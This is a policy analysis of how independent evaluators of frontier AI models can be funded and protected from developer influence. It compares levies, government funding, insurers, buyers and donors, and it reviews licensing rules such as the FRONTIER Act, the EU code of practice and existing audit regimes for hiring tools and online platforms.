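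In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the large credit rating agencies to agree to charge up front, so that an agency would earn something even if the issuer rejected its rating. This weakens the agency's incentive to inflate ratings, but an issuer can still hide the ratings it dislikes. Bolton and colleagues' analysis supports combining up-front fees with compulsory publication.

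### The US plan to assign rating agencies

In May 2010, after many top-rated mortgage investments had collapsed in 2007 and 2008, the US Senate passed an amendment by Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker on the rating of structured finance products, which are securities that bundle many loans, such as mortgages. A new board, rather than the issuer, would have chosen which agency gave each new product its first rating. The issuer would still have paid for that rating and could have bought others.

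The final Dodd–Frank Act replaced the board with a study by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, and left the agency largely free to decide what to do next. SEC staff published their report in December 2012 and recommended a round table, which took place in 2013. The SEC never set up an assignment system.

Opponents argued that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to do it well. A board that tried to reward accuracy would have to wait years to see which bonds defaulted, and might push agencies towards safe, similar ratings in the meantime. Investors might also take an assigned rating as a government endorsement, when Congress was trying to reduce their reliance on ratings. The industry also stood to lose a lot, because the largest agencies were doing well under the existing system.

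The Gujarat results partly answer the first objection, because auditors who were assigned their work became more accurate when someone checked them and paid them for accuracy. The second objection is harder to answer, because nobody can retest a mortgage bond's chance of default the way another auditor can remeasure a chimney's emissions ten days later. In AI evaluation, a back-check can test whether a model solves hacking tasks, but it can't establish whether the evaluator was right to judge the model safe.

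### A pool that developers pay into

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) is the closest proposal to the Gujarat pool. It proposes that developers pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. A large company with annual capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion would owe about $10 million to $50 million, so five such companies would raise between $50 million and $250 million a year.

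An evaluator paid from a shared fund would not lose its fee by upsetting one developer. Leverage would move to whoever runs the fund. Koivula and Tlaie propose an independent nonprofit that takes advice from industry and civil society, with initial money from the developers' own Frontier Model Forum. That would be a quick way to start, but developers can stop paying as long as contributions are voluntary. If one company supplied 40% of the money, it would have influence over the fund even without threatening to leave.

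A compulsory levy would prevent developers from withholding payment when they dislike an evaluation. US law makes listed companies pay a fee to support the board that oversees their auditors, and they cannot withhold it over an inspection they dislike. Capital spending would be a poor basis for the levy for developers that rent their computers from cloud companies, which do most of the spending. A levy on the computing used for training would be harder for these developers to avoid, but also harder to verify.

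The fund's staff would need to know which evaluators are good, and they could easily favour the methods they understand. An evaluator whose only client is the fund has as much reason to please the fund's managers as it once had to please a developer. Splitting the money between two or three funds would give evaluators other possible clients. More money would also increase the supply of evaluators, but slowly, because the fund would first bid for the same few people.

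### Government funding

Public funding gives ministers and legislators leverage over evaluators. Unlike developers, they answer to voters, but they may also want their country's AI industry to succeed, or be reluctant to admit that a system they have bought is unsafe. A change of government can end a programme regardless of the quality of its work.

Public funding removes the developer's fee but does not by itself make inspectors careful. In Gujarat, the court turned to private auditors because the state's inspectors were failing.

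*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* describes the trade-offs between ways of developing tests. A government body that builds its own tests has the most independence and can use classified information, but the work is expensive and does little to help outside evaluators grow. Working with contractors brings in expertise but requires more coordination. Grants allow several groups to try different methods and replicate one another's results, but the government has less control over quality. The paper proposes a larger role for publicly accountable bodies where preventing a risk matters most and private evaluators face other incentives.

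That seems right for tests involving pathogens or attacks on infrastructure, where much of the evidence has to stay secret anyway. For ordinary products, grants would probably buy more testing per dollar. In either case, a legislature could protect evaluators by fixing their budget for several years.

### Insurers

Insurers lose money if they believe a false safety report, so their interests are closer to the public's than a developer's are. Koivula and Tlaie cite a precedent from Germany, where more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers in response to a fatal boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865. The association grew into the TÜV inspection bodies, which now certify cars and medical devices.

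The insurer would gain leverage through the premium. If a credible evaluation cost $1 million and cut a developer's premium by $3 million, the developer would want one even if no law required it. The insurer could insist on choosing the evaluator, since a lenient one would cost it money.

But an insurer cares only about losses it would have to pay. Suppose a flaw has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage, and the policy pays at most $100 million. Finding and fixing the flaw is worth $100 million to society on average, but only $1 million to the insurer. The insurer would refuse to pay for a $2 million evaluation, even though it would be worthwhile for society. If courts would not hold the developer liable at all, the evaluation might be worth nothing to the insurer.

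Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that AI's potential harms are more global and systemic than those of cars, and they want clearer liability law. Insurers also lack loss records for AI like those they use to price boiler insurance. They are better suited to common failures, such as a chatbot giving customers wrong advice, than to a catastrophe that has never happened. Even for common failures, competition may weaken their oversight, because an insurer can win customers by demanding fewer inspections.

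### Buyers

A buyer that pays for its own test can choose the evaluator and set the terms, like the hospital in the earlier examples, which gives it the leverage that a developer would otherwise have. But expensive evaluations can be copied cheaply. If 200 hospitals would each benefit by $5,000 from a $300,000 evaluation of the same model, they would gain $1 million in total, yet no single hospital would pay for it. They could split the cost at $1,500 each, but every hospital would rather wait for the others to pay and then read the report for free. Investors similarly read photocopied bond ratings instead of paying for them.

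A trade association could collect the money for evaluations through its membership fees. Large buyers could also choose the evaluator themselves and require the developer to pay.

However, buyers do not always want accurate evaluations. A manager who has already recommended a product may prefer a good score, just as some investors welcome a generous rating that lets them buy a high-yielding bond under their own rules. Buyers also have little reason to pay for tests of harm to other people. A bank cares much more about whether a model makes mistakes with the bank's accounts than about whether it could help a stranger make a weapon. Funding from buyers would therefore increase the supply of product tests but leave most frontier safety work unfunded.

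### Evaluators who fund themselves

An evaluator could fund itself from savings or other work. This gives it the most freedom, but few can afford it. At a spending rate of 4% a year, an evaluator with annual costs of $20 million would need an endowment of $500 million.

Evaluators can also have financial ties to AI developers through their other work. According to Epoch AI's *Funders*, Epoch tries to charge clients at least as much as industry consultants do and spends the profit mainly on public research. Its clients have included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and it also writes about these companies' models. Epoch says one thing it looks for in a project is full editorial independence over anything it publishes.

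Epoch AI also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares, reasoning that gains would give it more money if AI grows quickly, which is when its work matters most. That is a sensible hedge for a forecasting organisation. It is harder to defend for an evaluator, because a report that hurt AI companies' share prices would also reduce the evaluator's savings. A broad fund without technology companies would avoid that problem.

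### Evaluators' finances in 2026

Donors pay for most of the best-known independent evaluations. CNBC (2026) compared METR's recent fundraising with its latest tax filing and reported on Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry-specific tasks.

| Organisation | Money raised in 2026 | Earlier position |
|---|---|---|
| METR | About $71 million in commitments over six months | $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 |
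| Epoch AI | A $22.7 million grant in October | Largest earlier grant $8.5 million, in April 2025 |
| Vals AI | A $40 million funding round in August | Eight employees, now about 30 |

METR's two figures are not directly comparable, because a commitment may cover several years, whereas METR received the $13.6 million in one. The increase is still large. METR's first funding on an institutional scale came through the Audacious Project, a group of donors that committed about $38 million in 2024 to a joint project of METR and the research organisation RAND, according to RAND (2024).

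Vals AI's investors want a return, so the company will eventually need customers, and the developers whose models it tests are among the most likely.

Money is no longer the main limit on METR's work. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so the new commitments exceed $1.4 million for each. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that it has still been struggling to hire enough researchers. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, posting as elizabethbarnes on the Effective Altruism Forum, explained that METR has to understand increasingly complex safety arguments, so it needs people who might otherwise work for the developers. It competes with those companies on pay while refusing their fees. A new payer could help METR compete for staff, but it can't quickly increase the number of people able to do the work.

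### Donors who own AI shares

Philanthropy gives leverage to a few donors, consistent with the concentration that *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found. Epoch AI is an extreme case. Its public list shows about $48 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving since 2022, roughly 95% of the total for donations with a listed amount. If Coefficient Giving stopped giving, no other donor on the list could come close to replacing it.

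Bak-Coleman argues that donors who invest in AI companies recreate the conflict of interest that evaluators avoid by refusing developers' fees. These billionaires give to charities, which then support the evaluators. In his view, passing the money through a nonprofit does not remove the influence. He asks how people would react if oil investors funded the organisations that inspected oil companies. He also applies METR's own test to the field, asking whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust an assessment materially less.

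Some donors to AI evaluators have financial ties to AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, and Jaan Tallinn, who has given $600,000 to Epoch, were early investors in Anthropic. METR refuses donations that come from employees of frontier AI companies or are made at their direction, but this rule does not cover investors. METR thanks individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that has invested in Anthropic.

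How much such a tie matters depends on how much money the donor could gain or lose. A donor who owns 0.1% of a developer gains only $10,000 if an evaluator's silence saves the company $10 million, which is little reason to interfere. But if the company is worth $1 trillion and a harsh report would lower its share price by 1%, the same donor could lose $10 million. That is enough to worry about, although the donor would still need a way to influence the report.

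Bak-Coleman expects to hear that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. This is only a partial answer, because although the donor no longer gets richer when the shares rise, the charity has more to give away, and its staff may care a great deal about that. Many of these donors also give because they fear AI, which is an opposing motive, but neither motive reliably cancels the other.

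The best reply to Bak-Coleman is that nobody has yet found a source of money that is both as large and free of ties. Developers have the most direct conflict, governments promote and buy AI, and insurers and buyers have so far paid for little frontier work. Even donors with no special interest in AI are hard to separate from it. The group behind the Audacious Project includes the Gates Foundation, whose fortune came from Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. Almost any large endowment also owns shares in technology companies. An evaluator that turned away every funder with AI holdings might have to close or start charging developers.

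This reply justifies taking the money for now, but it doesn't answer Bak-Coleman's point about public trust. Evaluators could do more to address it without finding new donors. They could limit the share of their budget that comes from any one donor, ask for several years' money up front so that a donor cannot withhold the next payment over an unwelcome report, and keep donors from seeing reports before publication. If a donor objects to these terms, the evaluator has a good reason to seek other funding.

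## Licensing and independence rules for evaluators

Better terms with donors would make an evaluator more independent, but they would not make a developer give it access. A law can require access, even from developers that would never volunteer for testing, and fine those that withhold records. A regulator that licenses evaluators can put a bad one out of business, whereas a dissatisfied client can only take its own contract elsewhere. A law can also forbid developers to punish evaluators, or the employees who talk to them, for reporting honestly.

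Several recent proposals rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to assess AI developers. The most detailed is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. A shorter New York State Assembly bill, A11636 (2026), would add yearly verification to the state's AI safety law.

| Text | Form | Main rule |
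|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | House bill, July 2026 | Large developers hire an auditor every year, and the very largest also hire a licensed IVO |
| Illinois SB 315 | State law, with audits from 2028 | Large developers hire an auditor every year |
| New York A11636 | State bill, July 2026 | Large developers hire a verifier every year, which needs state accreditation from 2029 |
| California SB 813 | State bill, 2025 | Private bodies approved by the state certify the models of developers that volunteer |
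| California AB 1405 | State bill, 2025 | AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which takes complaints about them |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary code, July 2025 | Signatories use qualified independent evaluators for models that pose systemic risks |

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The same article quotes policy reporter Rebecca Kern as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the Illinois and New York laws. Their involvement makes a similar federal law easier to pass, but it also means that the companies facing the audits helped shape the rules.

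The New York bill went to an Assembly committee on 29 July. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing their own new obligations on developers in several areas, including third-party audits. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said the Act would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

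On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would preserve stronger state laws. She had not released the text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), and it is unclear whether Obernolte supports the change. Democrats will control both houses from January, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

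### The FRONTIER Act and the New York bill

The FRONTIER Act has two kinds of outside check. A developer needs an annual audit if it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It also needs an IVO if that revenue exceeds $5 billion and that spending reaches $10 billion. The auditor checks whether the developer follows its own safety framework, and the IVO judges whether the framework is good enough.

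| | FRONTIER Act: annual audit | FRONTIER Act: IVO | New York A11636 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who licenses | Nobody | The Commerce Department | Nobody until 2029, then a state office |
| Who hires and pays | The developer, with no pay based on the result | The developer, with fee rules left to regulators | The developer, with no pay based on the result |
| Access | All reasonably necessary records, staff and systems, but the developer may ban copying and note-taking | The same, with narrower security restrictions | Unredacted safety documents and other necessary material |
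| Conflicts | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | The IVO must show independence from the AI industry | Neither side may have a financial stake in the other until 2029, when accreditation rules take over |
| Records | The developer keeps the report while it deploys the model and for five more years | The developer and the IVO keep the report and supporting material for five years | The developer keeps the report for five years |
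| Evaluator's liability | No special protection | Immunity from most lawsuits over catastrophes | No special protection |

Only the IVO rules require anyone to keep the material behind a report. An annual auditor might read a developer's logs on the premises and leave without copies. If a regulator later doubted the audit, it would have the auditor's conclusions but depend on the developer for the evidence. Requiring the developer to keep unaltered copies of everything the auditor examined would fix this without the files leaving the premises.

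The IVO rules also address several problems that METR and others encountered in 2026. An IVO sends its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it first. The report must describe any material limits on access. Officials can see the unredacted version and can order another assessment as a back-check to reproduce or validate the findings.

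New York's bill handles publication better than the FRONTIER Act because the verifier, rather than the developer, writes and publishes the public summary. The verifier must also report whether the developer's redactions are lawful and whether the developer's public statements about catastrophic risk contradict the findings. But the summary may not contain anything that would endanger trade secrets or security, and the bill does not specify who decides whether something would do so in a dispute.

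A very large developer that refused an IVO access could be fined up to $1 million a day. That is a large penalty for withholding a few routine documents. But if hiding a record for a month let a developer keep $100 million of revenue from a new model, the $30 million fine would be too small to deter it.

### How a developer could still influence its IVO

The developer chooses its IVO and pays it. The FRONTIER Act bans pay that depends on the result for annual audits, but it has no such ban for IVOs. Instead, it requires regulators to write rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest and funding, which would probably include a ban but do not have to.

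The bill does not stop a developer from replacing an IVO after a harsh report or require the developer to explain why. This puts pressure on IVOs to soften their reports, the same pressure credit rating agencies faced from bond issuers. The Commerce Department could reduce it by setting a minimum contract length and requiring developers to get its consent before dismissing an IVO early. Congress could go further by having the department assign IVOs and pay them from a levy.

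An IVO should worry more about losing its licence than about losing one client. The department must revoke the licence if, for example, the IVO's independence is compromised or the IVO seriously departs from its approved plan. An IVO also loses its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

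This gives IVOs a reason to report flaws even when the developer would rather they did not. It could also produce defensive reports. An IVO that lists 60 possible weaknesses has a better excuse later than one that lists only the three it worries about, but the developer and the regulator would struggle to find those three in the longer list. Requiring IVOs to rank their findings would help.

Revoking a license may also be difficult. If the government licensed three IVOs and each served two developers, closing one would leave two developers without a verifier and the other IVOs short of staff. Officials might tolerate poor work to avoid that. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four large firms remained to audit most of the world's biggest companies, which gave regulators a similar reason to avoid losing another.

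The shortage could delay the scheme's start. Very large developers have one year to hire an IVO, counted from when the department licenses the first one with room for a client. That year never begins if strict independence rules exclude every experienced evaluator. Licensing firms that have large contracts from developers would start the scheme sooner, but with the conflicts of interest it was meant to avoid.

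Employees who talk to IVOs would have little protection. The June draft of the bill would have banned retaliation against employees and independent contractors who reported violations of federal AI law, according to Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. In *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*, the advocacy group ARI objected that the July version gives whistleblowers no way to report a breach of the new rules. Anyone could confidentially report a serious safety incident, but that would not cover an engineer who knew the developer was giving its IVO incomplete logs. After OpenAI dismissed three researchers in a dispute involving their contacts with outside evaluators, an engineer might well say nothing.

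### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models with systemic risk, and following the code of practice is one way to show that they comply. Signatories agree to use qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they have searched early and found nobody suitable. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a company that dislikes outside testing could avoid it by searching half-heartedly.

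Signatories to the code promise not to take legal or technical action against independent evaluators for testing models or publishing findings in good faith, if the evaluators follow certain conditions. This would stop a developer from suing an evaluator or closing the evaluator's account, but the developer could still decline to hire the evaluator again.

Europe has no licence for evaluators. The AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models, is developing a system for scoring evaluators. It presented a proposal at a workshop with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026 and published a report on the workshop in October. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* states that evaluators should have expertise in the relevant field and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational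 influence. The office says these are its current views and may change.

Scores could be more useful than a licence that treats every evaluator meeting the standard as equal. However, the office would need to set a minimum score for each criterion. If it only averaged the scores, an evaluator with 9 out of 10 for expertise and 1 for independence would tie with one that got 5 for both.

### Anthropic's draft bill

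In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, according to The Next Web. The government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the commerce secretary could issue a temporary order first and the courts would review it later.

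Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Without licences, the government could not remove a bad evaluator from the market. However, existing evaluators could start work sooner, and a new developer-friendly regulator could not exclude evaluators who were critical of developers. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it. The company has argued publicly for outside scrutiny, but it had an interest in how much power evaluators and regulators would get over it.

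### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain AI software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion to have an independent auditor test it for bias each year. The employer must also publish a summary. An auditor is disqualified if it helped develop or use the tool, or if it has a direct financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

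For each group of people, the auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool recommends 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. The city sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

For a 2024 paper on compliance, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and the required notices to applicants from 13.

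The 373 employers with no published report did not necessarily break the law. Some used no such software, and the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer can decide that its recruiters give the software slightly less weight than the rules require, and publish nothing. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is exempt.

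The city did little to find violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had received only two complaints in two years, and that the city's helpline had misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls on the subject. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

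The city's independence rule could not help when employers had no audit. The FRONTIER Act is less exposed to this problem because it uses computing power, revenue and spending to define who is covered, and it requires large developers to register with the government, so a handful of giant companies can't easily pretend to be exempt. They could still comply on paper by hiring an IVO that asks few questions, and New York's low compliance doesn't show how often that would happen.

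### Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act offers a better test of independence rules, because the companies it covers did hire auditors. Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year and to give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises.

The auditor's fee may not depend on the result. For a year before and after the audit, the auditor may not sell the platform other services related to the matters it audits. The same organisation may not audit a platform for more than ten consecutive years.

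These rules still allow some large conflicts of interest. An accounting firm could audit how a platform handles illegal content while earning far more from tax work for the platform, because tax is not one of the audited matters. A rule with the same wording might not prevent Accenture from selling Anthropic's software to businesses while it evaluates Anthropic. The ten-year limit also leaves an auditor with a great deal of future income to protect. Gujarat's three-year limit did not make its pollution auditors honest.

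The first round of audit reports appeared in late November 2024, mostly from large accounting firms. Several platforms received a negative overall opinion. These opinions are hard to compare because failing a single obligation makes the overall opinion negative, whether the failure is a missing entry in an advertising archive or a poor assessment of risks to children.

Auditors also had to judge whether platforms had met vague duties, such as taking reasonable measures against systemic risks, and they often used benchmarks and definitions that the platforms had supplied. In some reports, the auditor gave no conclusion on obligations that the European Commission was already investigating, so readers learned least about some of the most disputed questions.

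The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, its first fine under the act. It had opened that investigation in 2023, before any of the audits were public. The audits may have led platforms to fix problems quietly, but their effect is difficult to separate from that of the Commission's own investigators.

A frontier AI audit could go wrong in the same way. The FRONTIER Act's standard, whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, is even vaguer than the platforms' duties. An IVO that accepted the developer's estimate of the benefits could reach almost any conclusion without falsifying test results.

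### The case for competing verifiers

Supporters of IVOs see this flexibility as an advantage. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for not writing detailed technical standards into law (King). A fixed test could be obsolete within months, because models improve quickly and developers can train on known tests. If several IVOs used different methods, the government could compare them and drop those that fail.

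Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed and promotes the IVO model, argues that a competitive market will work if verifiers are accountable for real-world outcomes. It also wanted the government to have more power to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. Trahan's revised version would let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards.

Competition improves quality only if the people choosing an IVO want a good one, and any licensed IVO would satisfy the legal requirement, however lenient it was. Catastrophes are too rare to expose careless IVOs quickly. If an inadequately protected model has a 2% chance each year of causing a visible disaster, an IVO that has approved five such models has about a 90% chance of getting through a year without one. Regular back-checks would expose its weaknesses sooner.

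The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. The centre, a US digital rights group, cites as an example New York City's hiring law, which seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. The FRONTIER Act's IVOs would look only at catastrophic risks, meaning single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. They would not consider the harm from a chatbot that gave thousands of patients slightly worse advice, yet its developer could still advertise that a licensed organisation had verified its safety.

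### Immunity for verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would protect an IVO from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, provided only that it held a licence at the time. Victims could sue over a death or serious injury if they proved, by clear and convincing evidence, that the IVO's wilful misconduct caused it. This exception does not cover property damage. If an IVO took a bribe to hide a flaw and the model later destroyed $2 billion of equipment without hurting anyone, the owners could not recover anything from the IVO.

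Immunity lowers an IVO's expected loss from hiding a flaw, but the difference may be slight for a small IVO. In the earlier example, a 20% chance of losing $15 million, or an expected loss of $3 million, was just enough to keep an evaluator honest. Even without a lawsuit, losing its licence could cost a small IVO that much in future profits.

Now suppose the flaw also has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe for which a court would hold the IVO liable. Damages might reach billions of dollars, but an IVO with $20 million in assets can pay at most $20 million, so the risk of a lawsuit adds at most $200,000 to its expected loss.

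For a large consulting firm with $5 billion of assets, the same 1% risk could mean an expected loss of $50 million, far more than the expected loss from losing its licence. Immunity would therefore remove the greatest deterrent for the firms with the most to lose, which are also the most likely to have other business with developers.

Plaintiffs in a lawsuit can also find out what happened by demanding internal emails and test records. The bill would make them wait until the IVO has had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case. This saves honest IVOs the cost of fighting hopeless claims, but it makes misconduct harder to prove and so less likely to be exposed.

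The argument for some protection is still strong, because lawsuits would punish honest mistakes too. A jury looking back after a disaster may think a missed flaw was obvious, and insurers might refuse to cover evaluators against that risk. Immunity also lets an IVO discuss uncertain findings frankly, without worrying that every note will be used in court.

An IVO could still lose its licence, and prosecutors could still charge it under existing laws against lying to the government, because the immunity covers only claims for loss. The bill also forbids IVOs from making knowing misrepresentations, but the fines in its section on verification apply only to developers. Congress could extend those fines to IVOs and make immunity depend on conduct. An IVO would then keep its immunity for honest mistakes but lose it, including for property damage, if it hid a finding, concealed a financial tie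 or destroyed records.

### Safeguards in *Frontier AI Auditing*

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends safe harbours that protect auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices, but that still leave victims someone to sue. It also calls for standard contract terms that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

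To keep auditors honest, the paper proposes an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the US board that inspects the auditors of listed companies. This body would be a nonprofit whose standards need government approval, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It could also inspect an evaluator's files without redoing the whole evaluation, which suits a field where few people can repeat the tests.

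AVERI, the lead organisation behind the paper, wants audits to be mandatory for every frontier developer, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Several contributors work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work from mandatory audits but would also face much stricter inspection under the paper's proposals.

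The paper also proposes that audit findings expire when the assumptions behind them stop being true. An IVO that approved a model in January may not have considered the tools the developer gives the model in March. The FRONTIER Act partly adopts this idea by requiring an IVO to report within seven days if it decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, though the IVO would first have to learn about the change.

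The paper defines four levels of assurance for audits. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and at the highest, they can rule out significant deception by the company. Current practice reaches the lowest level at best, and the top two are not yet feasible. So if Congress created licensed IVOs next year, even an honest and well-funded one could miss a developer's deliberate deception. Its lead assessor would still have to certify that the report was accurate and omitted nothing material.
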